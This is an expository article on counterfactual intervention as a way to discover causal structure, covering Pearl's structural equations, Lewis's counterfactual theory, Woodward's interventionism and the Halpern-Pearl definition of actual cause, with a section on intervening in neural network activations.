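# Counterfactual intervention as a method for discovering causal structure

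## What it means to intervene on a system

Counterfactual intervention is a method for finding out how a system works by changing one part of it, in reality or in imagination, and comparing the result with what would have happened without the change. Doctors do this when they test a drug against a placebo. Judges do it in imagination when they ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. Researchers do it to artificial neural networks by overwriting numbers inside them while they run.

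The method matters because watching a system and acting on it support different conclusions. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, you see the lights on in a house and infer that someone is home. If you switch the lights on yourself, you learn nothing about whether anyone else is in, because you have broken the link between the lights and their usual cause.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known way to track such broken links, drawing on older work in genetics and economics. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) compares the framework his structural equations belong to with two other main ones. Causal conclusions in any of the three require assumptions beyond those needed to describe a correlation.

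### Variables, equations and arrows

A variable is a feature of a system that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and so do the gas level and the flame; the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are yes-or-no, 1 or 0: whether the gas is connected, whether someone presses the igniter, whether there is meat on the grill. Three structural equations, each a rule that gives a variable's value from the values of its direct causes, describe how the grill works:

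- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, all three equal 3. The knob, the igniter and the other variables whose values come from outside the model are *exogenous*. The variables with their own equations are *endogenous*. Anyone who uses the model also assumes many other things, such as that there is enough oxygen for a flame.

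The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable in whose equation it appears. The graph omits the form of the equations, so it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

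These equations look like algebra but run only one way, from right to left. Finishing the steak in the oven, for example, doesn't turn up the flame on the grill. This asymmetry shows when someone intervenes on a variable, which means setting it from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. To represent this, you replace the variable's equation with one that sets it to a constant and leave every other equation alone. Suppose a cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, producing a low flame whatever the gas level is. The flame's equation becomes Flame = 1. Changes pass only forwards along the arrows, so the meat now comes out rare while the gas level stays at 3.

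Pearl writes this operation as do(Flame = 1). Real manipulations are rarely this clean, and the philosopher James Woodward has set out conditions a manipulation must meet to count as an intervention. The familiar approximation is the randomised trial, where a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

### Two systems that look the same

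In system 1, A is a fair coin with values 1 and 0, and B copies A. In system 2, a third variable, C, is the fair coin, and both A and B copy it.

Someone who only watches will see A and B agree on every trial, at 1 about half the time and at 0 the other half. In both systems, the probability that B is 1 given that A is 1, written P(B = 1 | A = 1), is 1. No number of recorded trials of A and B can distinguish the two systems. The problem extends beyond coins. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any model in which variables depend on one another, a different model produces the same observations through a hidden common cause alone.

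Setting A to 1 changes the equations of system 1 to A = 1 and B = A, so B is always 1, and P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1. In system 2, the intervention fixes A at 1, but C is still a fair coin and B still copies it, so P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2. A single trial with A set to 1 and B at 0 rules out system 1, and in system 2 the chance of going ten trials without such a case is 1 in 1,024. Setting B to 1 instead would not distinguish the two systems, because A stays a fair coin in both.

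With coins, the watcher merely fails to learn something, but in messier systems the watcher can get the sign of an effect wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues model a disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this model only resistant patients show. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones. Yet if everybody got the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The records are accurate, but the drug looks beneficial in them because most of the people who got it were resistant.

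### One occasion, and Pearl's three levels

If A and B both came up 1 on one trial of the coin example, we can ask whether B would have been 1 if A had been 0. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The philosopher David Lewis had earlier explained such claims by comparing possible worlds. With structural equations, we can find the answer by a short calculation. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the general method, which is to infer the background values from what happened, then intervene and recompute.

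In system 1, the coin must have landed 1. If A had been set to 0, B would have been 0, because B copies A. In system 2, C must have landed 1, and setting A to 0 would not have changed C, so B would still have been 1. This answer is more definite than the one an experiment gives. In system 2, P(B = 1 | do(A = 0)) is only 1/2, because it concerns a new trial with a new toss, while the counterfactual concerns a trial in which the coin has already landed.

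When we suppose that an event had gone differently, we should hold the events before it fixed, though it is easy to change them by mistake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a small barn fire that a sprinkler puts out. To judge whether the barn would have burned down had the sprinkler failed, we should assume the fire still started, rather than infer from the idle sprinkler that there was presumably no fire. People asked such questions generally do assume the fire still started.

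Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or seeing, such as what I can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, or doing, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third is the counterfactual, or imagining, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. The third is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

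| Question | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Association: A is 1. How likely is it that B is 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Intervention: someone sets A to 1. How likely is it that B is 1? | 1 | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual: A and B were both 1. How likely is it that B would have been 1 had A been 0? | 0 | 1 |

System 1 is unusual because it is simple enough for experiments to settle the counterfactuals too. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which one coin decides who gets a treatment and a second coin affects who recovers. In the first world, patients recover if the second coin lands heads, whether or not they were treated. In the second world, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients recover on tails. In both worlds, a randomised trial would show that half of each group recovers and that the treatment has no average effect. But a patient who was treated and died would still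 have died without the treatment in the first world, and would have recovered without it in the second.

They go on to prove that cases like this are the norm, since in all but a vanishingly small set of models, facts at one level leave some questions at the level above open. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes the practical obstacle, which is that nobody can take subjects who have had a drug and run them again without it. Some writers have doubted whether claims at the third level mean anything, which is understandable when no trial can tell the two worlds apart. But questions of blame are third-level questions, and people are unlikely to stop asking them.

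The same gap separates general causal claims from claims about one occasion. "Smoking causes cancer" can be true when "His smoking caused his cancer" is false, and vice versa. In the disease model, the drug lowers overall survival from 40 to 25 per cent, yet the same equations imply that 30 per cent of the treated patients who survived would have died without it. For those patients, the drug was the *actual cause* of survival, meaning that it caused the outcome in their particular case.

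Identifying an actual cause requires the variables' actual values as well as the graph, and a rule for reaching a verdict from both. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each hold a rock, only Suzy throws, and the window breaks. The graph has an arrow from Billy to the window because a throw from him would have broken it, but he did not throw, so he did not cause the break. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no rule so far matches people's intuitions in every case.

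### Total, direct and indirect effects

One variable can affect another by several routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses an old example, a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill may raise the risk by one route and lower it by the other. The total effect is the difference that taking the pill makes by all routes together. The direct effect is the difference that remains when one holds the variables in between (here, pregnancy) fixed. The indirect effect is the part that occurs through those variables.

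Holding a variable fixed can mean two things. Suppose a drug causes headaches, for which people take aspirin, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. If an experimenter gives this patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug has an effect, which Pearl calls a *controlled* direct effect. The *natural* direct effect is the drug's effect when aspirin stays at the level the patient would have chosen without the drug. This patient would have taken none, so the natural direct effect is zero.

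Indirect effects are even harder to isolate, because the direct route has no intermediate variable to hold fixed. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he or she *would have* taken if given the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the patient does not recover, so the natural indirect effect is zero, as the direct effect was. Yet the total effect is a cure, because the drug and aspirin work only together. Unlike in a linear system, where influences add, the direct and indirect effects here do not sum to the total.

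In medicine, researchers can rarely measure the natural effects directly, because they would have to observe the same people both with and without the treatment.

### A trained network as a system of equations

A neural network is a long calculation that uses a very large number of weights, which are adjustable numbers set by training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the structure of the transformer, the design behind most language models. The input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, followed by a bank of simple units called neurons. After the final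 layer, the network converts the last vector into a score for every token that might come next.

The *residual stream*, a running total at each token position, links these parts. Every head and every bank of neurons reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the sum of all the outputs so far. Each head therefore has a direct effect, in the sense above, because its output is part of the final total, and an indirect effect, because later heads and neurons read that output and it influences what they add.

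A component is any part that an experimenter can read and set, such as a head, a neuron or a direction in a layer, and its activation is the value or vector it takes on a given input. The translation into Pearl's terms is direct. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three structural equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). The input X is exogenous, and the activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are endogenous. Forcing a neuron in H₂ to zero is an intervention of the same kind as the kerosene. Once the input and the intervention are fixed there is no randomness left. (When a chatbot gives two answers to one question, the dice usually come in afterwards, in the choice among the scored tokens.)

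An experimenter can read and set every activation in a neural network exactly, which no one can do with a patient. The experimenter can also run the same input twice, changing a single activation the second time, and the second run is the counterfactual for that input. Experimenters can even measure Pearl's natural effects by recording an activation on one input and copying it into a run on another, a technique known as activation patching.

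Researchers who intervene on a neural network want a causal graph small enough for a person to read, showing the parts that matter for a particular behaviour. Using interventions to recover the full graph would not be useful, because engineers already have it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network's causal graph as identical to its computation graph, the wiring diagram that its designers wrote down. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that, in simple networks, intervening on the neurons one by one would link each of them to every neuron downstream and so reproduce the architecture.

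## The view that a cause is what the outcome depended on

When an intervention changes an outcome, the outcome depended on whatever the experimenter changed. David Lewis held that causation is dependence of this kind, or a chain of such dependences.

He took the idea from a passage in which David Hume defined "cause" twice. Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object that another object follows, where objects like the second always follow objects like the first. He then restated this as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The restatement is a different theory, because it is about what would have happened if something had been missing rather than what regularly happens.

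Most of Hume's successors developed the first definition. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, set out to replace a version in which a cause is an indispensable part of some set of actual conditions that, given the laws of nature, guarantees the effect. Too many things fit that description. In the right circumstances, a low barometer reading guarantees that a storm is coming, but it doesn't cause the storm. A second gunman who stood ready to shoot, and would certainly have hit, can also fit the description even though he never fired. Lewis admitted he had no proof that regularity theories were beyond repair, but he thought it was time to try something else.

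### Closest worlds

The great drawback of Hume's second definition was that nobody had a clear account of counterfactuals. If I struck this match, it would light, but only because there is oxygen in the room and the match is dry. To judge the claim, we have to hold some facts fixed and see what follows. Presumably these are the facts that would still be true if I struck the match, but to identify them we have to judge another counterfactual.

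Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, credit Robert Stalnaker and Lewis with the way out of this circle. Both ranked possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) by overall similarity to the actual world. On Lewis's rule, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A and without C. It also holds trivially when A is impossible. "If I struck the match, it would light" is true because some world where I strike it and it lights is more similar to ours than any where I strike it and it doesn't.

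The rule also explains why adding a condition can reverse the answer. The match would light if I struck it, but not if I struck it and there were no oxygen, because the closest world where both conditions hold is not the closest world where I strike the match. Collins and colleagues compare this to looking for a shop, where the nearest town with a bank may have no hardware store, while the nearest town with a bank and a restaurant has one.

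Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one. Few philosophers agree, but the rule doesn't depend on that belief. The vagueness of "overall similarity" is harder to dismiss. Lewis accepted that vagueness and concluded that causation is vague too.

Lewis used counterfactuals to define causal dependence. If c and e are distinct events that both happened, e depends causally on c if e would not have happened without c. The events must be distinct to rule out cases like this one: you would not have said "Hello" loudly if you hadn't said "Hello", but the one did not cause the other, because they are not separate events. The definition does not single out one of an event's many causes as *the* cause. Lewis later agreed with a scoffer that, on his theory, your birth is a cause of your death, and he added that we seldom say so because it is too obvious to mention.

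This view has several strengths. It fits our ordinary idea of a cause as something that made a difference. It also explains measurement, since a working barometer is one whose reading would have been different, over a wide range, had the pressure been different. And it allows for causes that don't guarantee their effects. Suppose you wire a bomb to a Geiger counter so that it explodes if the counter clicks often enough in ten minutes, and the bomb explodes. Nothing guaranteed the explosion, so under the old regularity theory it had no cause. But it would not have happened without your wiring, so under this view the wiring was a cause. Lewis later extended the definition to cases where the effect might have happened anyway, by requiring only that its chance would have been much lower without the cause.

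### Why the past stays fixed

The barometer is also a problem for Lewis's account if we reason carelessly about counterfactuals. Suppose a drop in air pressure lowered the reading and then brought a storm. If we reason that the pressure would have stayed high had the reading stayed high, and so there would have been no storm, then the storm depended on the reading, and the account wrongly implies that the barometer caused the storm.

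Philosophers call the first step *backtracking*, because it reasons from an effect back to its cause. Lewis rejected this step. He held that if the reading had stayed high, the pressure would have dropped anyway and the barometer would have been faulty. A barometer is small and delicate, so a world where one goes wrong is closer to ours than a world with different weather. The pressure would still have been low and the storm would still have come, so the storm did not depend on the reading. The same is true of the coins in system 2, where setting A leaves C, and therefore B, unchanged.

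The simpler rule that causes must come before their effects wouldn't exclude the low reading as a cause of the storm, because the reading does come first. Lewis also disliked ruling out backward causation by definition, since physicists might one day have reason to propose it.

People do backtrack in ordinary speech, and Lewis conceded that it sounds natural enough to say that if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been higher. He needed only one legitimate interpretation of counterfactuals on which the past is held fixed, and a reason to prefer it.

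Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time settles its state at every other time. A world with exactly our laws that differs from ours in any way now must have differed throughout its past. Lewis thought it absurd that a trivial change today should require a different history, so he allowed the closest worlds to contain a small miracle, meaning a violation of our laws. In these worlds, everything happens as it did in ours until just before the event in question. Then the miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing, prevents the event, and everything afterward follows our laws again.

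Lewis had to explain why matching the past should count for more than matching the future. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Critics objected that Lewis's rule implies there would have been no war, because a world where Nixon presses the button and a wire fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that we should start from the counterfactuals we are sure of and work out which similarities must matter. He concluded that the most similar worlds are those that, above all, avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law, and after that match ours *perfectly* over the largest region of space and time. The failed wire prevents the war, but Nixon still remembers pressing the button, so the match is not perfect.

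Elga illustrates the argument in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* with Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. To get a world where she doesn't, we can keep the past and have her neurons misfire shortly before 8:00, so that she puts the egg back in the fridge. If we instead keep the future from 8:05 onwards, that world must still contain a cooked egg in the pan, Gretta's memory of cracking it, and perhaps a neighbour's video. Lewis thought that faking all these traces at once would take a huge miracle, whereas keeping the past takes only a small one. He concluded that later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round.

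Elga shows that a small miracle is enough in both directions. If we run the actual world backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which seals around it. The laws permit this, but an enormous number of molecules have to move in exact coordination. If we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05, the disturbance spreads to their neighbours and the waves never form. As we continue backwards, the egg sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

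Viewed forwards in time, this world contains a puddle of rotten slime that slowly turns fresh and warms up until, at 8:05, it looks exactly like an egg that Gretta cracked five minutes earlier. Her memory and the neighbour's video come about in similarly strange ways. All of this is extremely unlikely, but apart from the one small miracle it obeys the laws of nature. Lewis had assumed that a world without the cracking would contain no traces of it until a miracle put them there, but in Elga's world false traces are already present. The same construction works for milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping, so the exceptions are common.

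Collins and colleagues call the problem serious but warn against overstating it. One possible fix is to change the standards of similarity to give weight to entropy, a measure of disorder. And the objection applies only to Lewis's explanation of why we hold the past fixed, not to the practice itself. Still, Lewis could not simply adopt a rule such as "hold fixed whatever the event did not cause", because he was trying to say what causation is without presupposing it. Pearl avoids this difficulty by starting with the causal arrows already drawn, but he doesn't explain where their direction comes from either.

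### Two assassins

Defining causation as direct dependence alone would exclude some causes. In a standard example set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. A fires and kills him, and B, who sees A pull her trigger, doesn't fire. The death did not depend on A's taking aim, because if she hadn't, B would have fired. It didn't depend on B's taking aim either, so direct dependence doesn't distinguish A, who killed the dictator, from B, who didn't.

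This is *preemption*, in which one cause brings about the outcome but a backup would have done so in its absence. Lewis dealt with it by defining c as a cause of e if a chain of actual events runs from c to e, with each event depending on the one before. A's bullet would not have been halfway to its target if A had not taken aim. The death depended on the bullet being there, because B had by then decided not to shoot. Two steps of dependence therefore connect A to the death, but none connect B to it.

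The second step relies on the ban on backtracking. Otherwise someone could argue that if the bullet had not been in the air, A would not have fired, B would have, and the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis replies that A would still have pulled the trigger, but her shot would somehow have failed, and B would already have stood down.

Chains make causation transitive (if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e), which has odd results. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking allowed him to keep walking, but it seems perverse to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking. In another example, from Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame sets light to something nearby. Transitivity makes the salts a cause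 of the second fire, though they seem to have had nothing to do with it.

The salts are the easier case. L. A. Paul pointed out that they caused the flame's colour, whereas the flame's touching the material caused the fire, so the effect in the first link is not the cause in the second. The boulder case has no such mismatch. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis accepted the odd result for all such cases. Suppose Black makes a move against Red, Red makes a good countermove, and Red wins. Lewis thought that Black's move did cause Red's victory. He suggested that we hesitate to say so partly because moves like Black's generally help Black, and partly because Red would have won without it. But the dictator would also have died without A, and nobody denies that A caused the death. Lewis added that historians routinely trace such chains, and that moves often backfire.

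This is a fair point against anyone who invokes dependence only when it suits them, but it hardly makes the boulder's role sound more natural. If we gave up transitivity, we would need another way to show that A was a cause.

### Two rocks

Chains of dependence do not help if the backup cause is still on its way when the outcome occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks, this time at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

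An intermediate event solved the assassins' case, but Suzy's rock in mid-flight does not solve this one. It depended on her throw, but the shattering did not depend on it, because Billy's rock was right behind. Assassin B had stood down before A's bullet landed, whereas Billy's rock failed to break the bottle only because Suzy's had already broken it. Lewis called the assassins' case *early* preemption and this one *late* preemption.

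If both rocks hit at the same instant, each hard enough to break the bottle, the shattering is *overdetermined*. It did not depend on either throw, directly or through a chain of dependences, but it did depend on the pair, since the bottle would have survived if neither child had thrown. Lewis set such cases aside as "useless as test cases because I lack firm naive opinions about them". He was willing to call both throws causes, or neither, as long as they were treated alike. That is reasonable enough for someone testing a definition against intuition, but it is less help to an investigator who removes one throw at a time and finds that neither made a difference.

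### Lewis's repairs

An obvious response to late preemption is that, without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, and that this would have been a different shattering. This view treats events as *fragile*, meaning that a small change in when or how an event happens makes it a different event. That is plainly right in some cases. If nobody had hanged the outlaw Ned Kelly, he would still have died eventually, but his death would have been a different event.

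If every event is fragile, far too many things count as causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner counts as a cause of his death. A distant planet's gravity makes a minute difference to the path of Suzy's rock, so the planet would count as a cause of the bottle's breaking. We also usually think that an event could have happened a little later and still been the same event.

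In 1986 Lewis tried *quasi-dependence*. If Suzy threw in exactly the same way with Billy absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the bottle is the same with or without Billy, so Lewis proposed to count it as causal in both cases. This gives the right answer for the rocks and the assassins.

Lewis abandoned quasi-dependence because of *trumping*, a kind of preemption that Jonathan Schaffer discovered. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. But as far as anyone knows, nothing interrupts the process that starts with the sergeant's shout. That process may be just like the one that occurs when the sergeant shouts alone, which is certainly causal. Quasi-dependence then makes the sergeant a cause as well. The major's order might block some signal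 in the soldiers' brains, but Lewis replied that it might not, and that a theory of causation has to allow for that.

In his last theory, from 2000, Lewis considered whether, when and how the effect would have happened, rather than only whether. This extended Paul's suggestion that c is a cause of e if, without c, e would have happened later or not at all. Lewis also considered differences in whether, when and how c happened, and called slightly different versions of either event *alterations*. In this theory, c *influences* e if a substantial range of alterations of c would have led to different alterations of e, and c causes e if a chain of influence runs from c to e.

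Lewis's influence account distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The account also distinguishes the major's order from the sergeant's. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have had no effect. Influence comes in degrees, so Lewis could grant that Billy's rock has a tiny gravitational effect on the shattering and still say that Suzy's throw was much more of a cause.

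The weak point is the phrase "not-too-distant", which Lewis used to limit the alterations that count. If Billy had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, the shattering would have been different. Lewis has to say that this change is too distant, while similar changes to Suzy's throw are not. He gave no measure of distance. One objection to treating events as fragile was that it made too many things causes, and many of them still count as causes under influence. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thought it obvious that the rain did not cause the fire. Lewis was prepared to say that what delays an event can be among its causes, which is consistent, but most people would not say that the rain caused the fire.

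Defining causation as influence did not remove the need for chains either. Harry Frankfurt imagined a neuroscientist who reads Jones's brain and will take control if Jones is about to do anything other than what she wants. Jones is already going to do what she wants, so she does nothing. His initial brain state caused what he did, but no change to it would have changed his behaviour. Lewis had to trace the influence through an intermediate stage, just after the neuroscientist has decided not to interfere. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that Hall's counterexample is more damaging than Schaffer's because it has no such steps of influence to trace.

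### Testing by removal

These cases show that removing something from a system can give better evidence that it was a cause than that it wasn't. Lewis held that dependence between distinct events is enough for causation. If you remove something, leave everything before it as it was, and the outcome no longer happens, you have good evidence that the thing was a cause. Some philosophers dispute even this where one event merely stops another from getting in the way. If the outcome still happens, you have learned much less, because a backup may have produced it. The dictator dies whether you remove A or B, although A shot him and B did nothing. The same problem arises in studying genes and brains, which also have backups.

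An investigator can do better by borrowing from Lewis's repairs. Stopping A's bullet in mid-air, after B has stood down, saves the dictator, which shows that A's shot was the cause. Removing the backup is less conclusive. The bottle's breaking depends on each child's throw when the other child is absent, so removing Billy and then Suzy shows only that either child could have broken it. Altering the throws works better, since a change in Suzy's aim moves the point where the bottle breaks and a change in Billy's does not. But the experimenter has to record how the bottle broke, because a record of only whether it broke would show no difference between the children.

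## The view that a cause is what one could change to change the outcome

Lewis asked what would have happened without the cause, while many scientists ask whether they could change one thing by changing another. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Cook and Campbell's textbook on experiments: "Causation implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary."

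Philosophers long resisted defining a cause as something one could change to change the outcome. Manipulating something means causing it to change, so the definition looks circular. It also seems to exclude causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, which causes the tides.

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid the circularity by proposing that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argued that everyone knows from early childhood what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another, and that this experience requires no prior idea of causation. But nobody has experienced causing an earthquake by rubbing continental plates together. Menzies and Price replied that seismologists' artificial simulations resemble the real plates in the relevant respects. However, small models often leave out processes that matter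 at full scale, so the resemblance has to be causal, which makes the account circular again.

A change can be freely chosen and still fail to show what causes what. Suppose someone looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle by hand to match. Low readings still come before storms, yet the needle doesn't cause the storms. Pearl and Woodward therefore define an intervention by its causal connections to the rest of the system, without mentioning people. A natural event can qualify, and scientists call this a "natural experiment".

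### What counts as an intervention

*Interventionism Defended* (McCain, 2015) sets out Woodward's definition in full. The definition has four conditions, which concern a supposed cause X, an outcome Y and an intervention variable I. In a drug trial, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and I is whatever the experimenter does to get some patients to take the drug and others not to.

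The intervention, I, must cause a change in the suspected cause, X. If an experimenter mails pills to half the patients and those patients all throw the pills away, the experimenter learns nothing about the drug by comparing the two halves.

The intervention I must also act as a switch that turns off X's other causes, so that X depends on I alone. Suppose the experimenter assigns doses at random, but doctors keep adjusting them to each patient's blood pressure. In the disease model described earlier, high blood pressure is a sign of natural resistance, so the patients on high doses would again be the ones the drug helps. Some experiments don't need a condition this strict. If researchers give people random amounts of money on top of their wages, income still depends on wages, but the random part does not, and the researchers can study its effects. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines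 call this a "soft" intervention.

Any effect of the intervention I on the outcome Y must go through the supposed cause X. Handing patients a pill breaks this condition if they recover because they expect to, and a useless drug can then appear to work if the other patients get nothing. The condition does allow X to affect Y through intermediate steps, such as a drug helping patients recover by lowering their blood pressure.

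A manipulation that changes other causes of the outcome along with X is called *fat-handed*. The philosopher Michael Strevens imagines an experimenter who wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease. The experimenter gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. Salt hardens the arteries, so the people who drink more water get more heart disease, even if the water is harmless.

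Finally, the intervention I must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route outside X. The barometer experiment violates this condition. Turning the needle does not affect the weather, so the experimenter is not fat-handed, but the chosen settings track the air pressure, which causes the storms. In a randomised trial, assigning treatment by coin toss rules out such tracking, and dummy pills give both groups the same expectations.

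Fat-handedness is harder to avoid when one variable is made up of others. Nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move. If an intervention on temperature had to leave the molecules' motion unchanged, no such intervention would be possible, and temperature would cause nothing. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects that requirement. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* still treats such interventions as fat-handed, and uses this to explain how a mechanism is related to its parts without saying that either causes the other.

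### Modularity and invariance

Pearl instead starts from the equations, each of which represents a mechanism that one could disrupt without disrupting the others. This property is called *modularity*. For example, lighting kerosene in the grill changed the equation for the flame but not the one for the gas level.

Modularity matters because, as with the two coin systems, different sets of equations can fit the same observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of the following case, in which U and V stand for outside influences:

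- Y = X + U
- Z = 2X + 3Y + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 5X + 3U + V. This new equation fits passive observations of X, Y and Z exactly as well as the old one. If X is 1 and both outside influences are 0, then Y is 1 and Z is 5 in either version.

Setting Y to 0 lowers Z to 2 if the original pair of equations describes the real mechanisms. The new equation doesn't contain Y, so it still predicts 5. It assumes that Y's usual mechanism is intact, so it fails when someone interferes with that mechanism.

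Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. If U is 4, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 5. Pearl defines the causal effect of this setting as the resulting value of Y (or its probabilities, when chance is involved), which includes U's contribution. Woodward compares two settings of X. Y is 4 when X is 0 and 5 when X is 1, so changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1.

Woodward requires a causal relationship to be *invariant*, which Hoerl, McCormack and Beck, in *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, describe as holding under a range of interventions. It can have exceptions outside that range. Turning the grill's knob from 1 to 3 raises the flame as the equation predicts, and this relationship is causal within its range even though a strong enough jet of gas might blow the flame out. By contrast, the link between the barometer and the storm fails as soon as someone sets the needle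 independently of the pressure.

An intervention works much like Lewis's small miracle, since both change the supposed cause without changing its past. But the two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a safe is open, with its dial at 15, the only setting that opens it. On Lewis's rule, the claim "If the dial were somewhere between 10 and 30, the safe would be open" is true, because the closest world where the dial is in that range is the actual one. For an interventionist the claim is false, because most ways of putting the dial in that range leave the safe shut, which is what someone trying to open it would need to know.

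### Total, contributing and direct causes

"Does X cause Y?" can have several correct answers, depending on what the experimenter holds fixed. Take the contraceptive pill again, and suppose it raises the level of a clotting chemical. To keep the numbers simple, suppose too that every woman who doesn't take it becomes pregnant:

- Chemical = Pill
- Pregnancy = 1 − Pill
- Risk of thrombosis = Chemical + Pregnancy

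The risk is 1 whether or not a woman takes the pill. Woodward's definitions give these results:

| Kind of cause | What the experimenter holds fixed while changing the pill | Is the pill this kind of cause of the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Nothing | No, because the two routes cancel |
| Contributing | Every variable that is not on the route in question | Yes, along both routes |
| Direct | Every other variable except the risk itself | No, because it acts only through the chemical and pregnancy |

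If the experimenter holds the chemical at 0, the pill lowers the risk from 1 to 0 by preventing pregnancy. If the experimenter holds pregnancy at 0 instead, the pill raises the risk from 0 to 1. Researchers who measured only the overall risk would correctly find that the pill makes no difference to it, but they would be wrong to conclude that the pill does nothing.

### Which throw broke the bottle

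These definitions concern what variables can do in general. To say which of two thrown rocks broke a bottle on one occasion, we need a definition of an actual cause. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, published one with Pearl in 2001, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a simpler version. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three things are true:

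1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did happen.
2. There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and set X to a different value, the outcome does not happen.
3. X contains nothing superfluous.

The last clause is needed because X can stand for several variables at once. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too.

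For the rocks, ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle (ST = 1, BT = 1). Suzy's rock hits it (SH = 1), Billy's doesn't (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If we set ST to 0, Billy's rock hits instead and the bottle still shatters. But if we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering. In practice, this test would mean stopping Suzy from throwing and catching Billy's rock in mid-air.

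No such test works for Billy. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits. The definition lets us hold ST and SH only at their actual values, which are both 1, so the bottle shatters whatever else we hold fixed.

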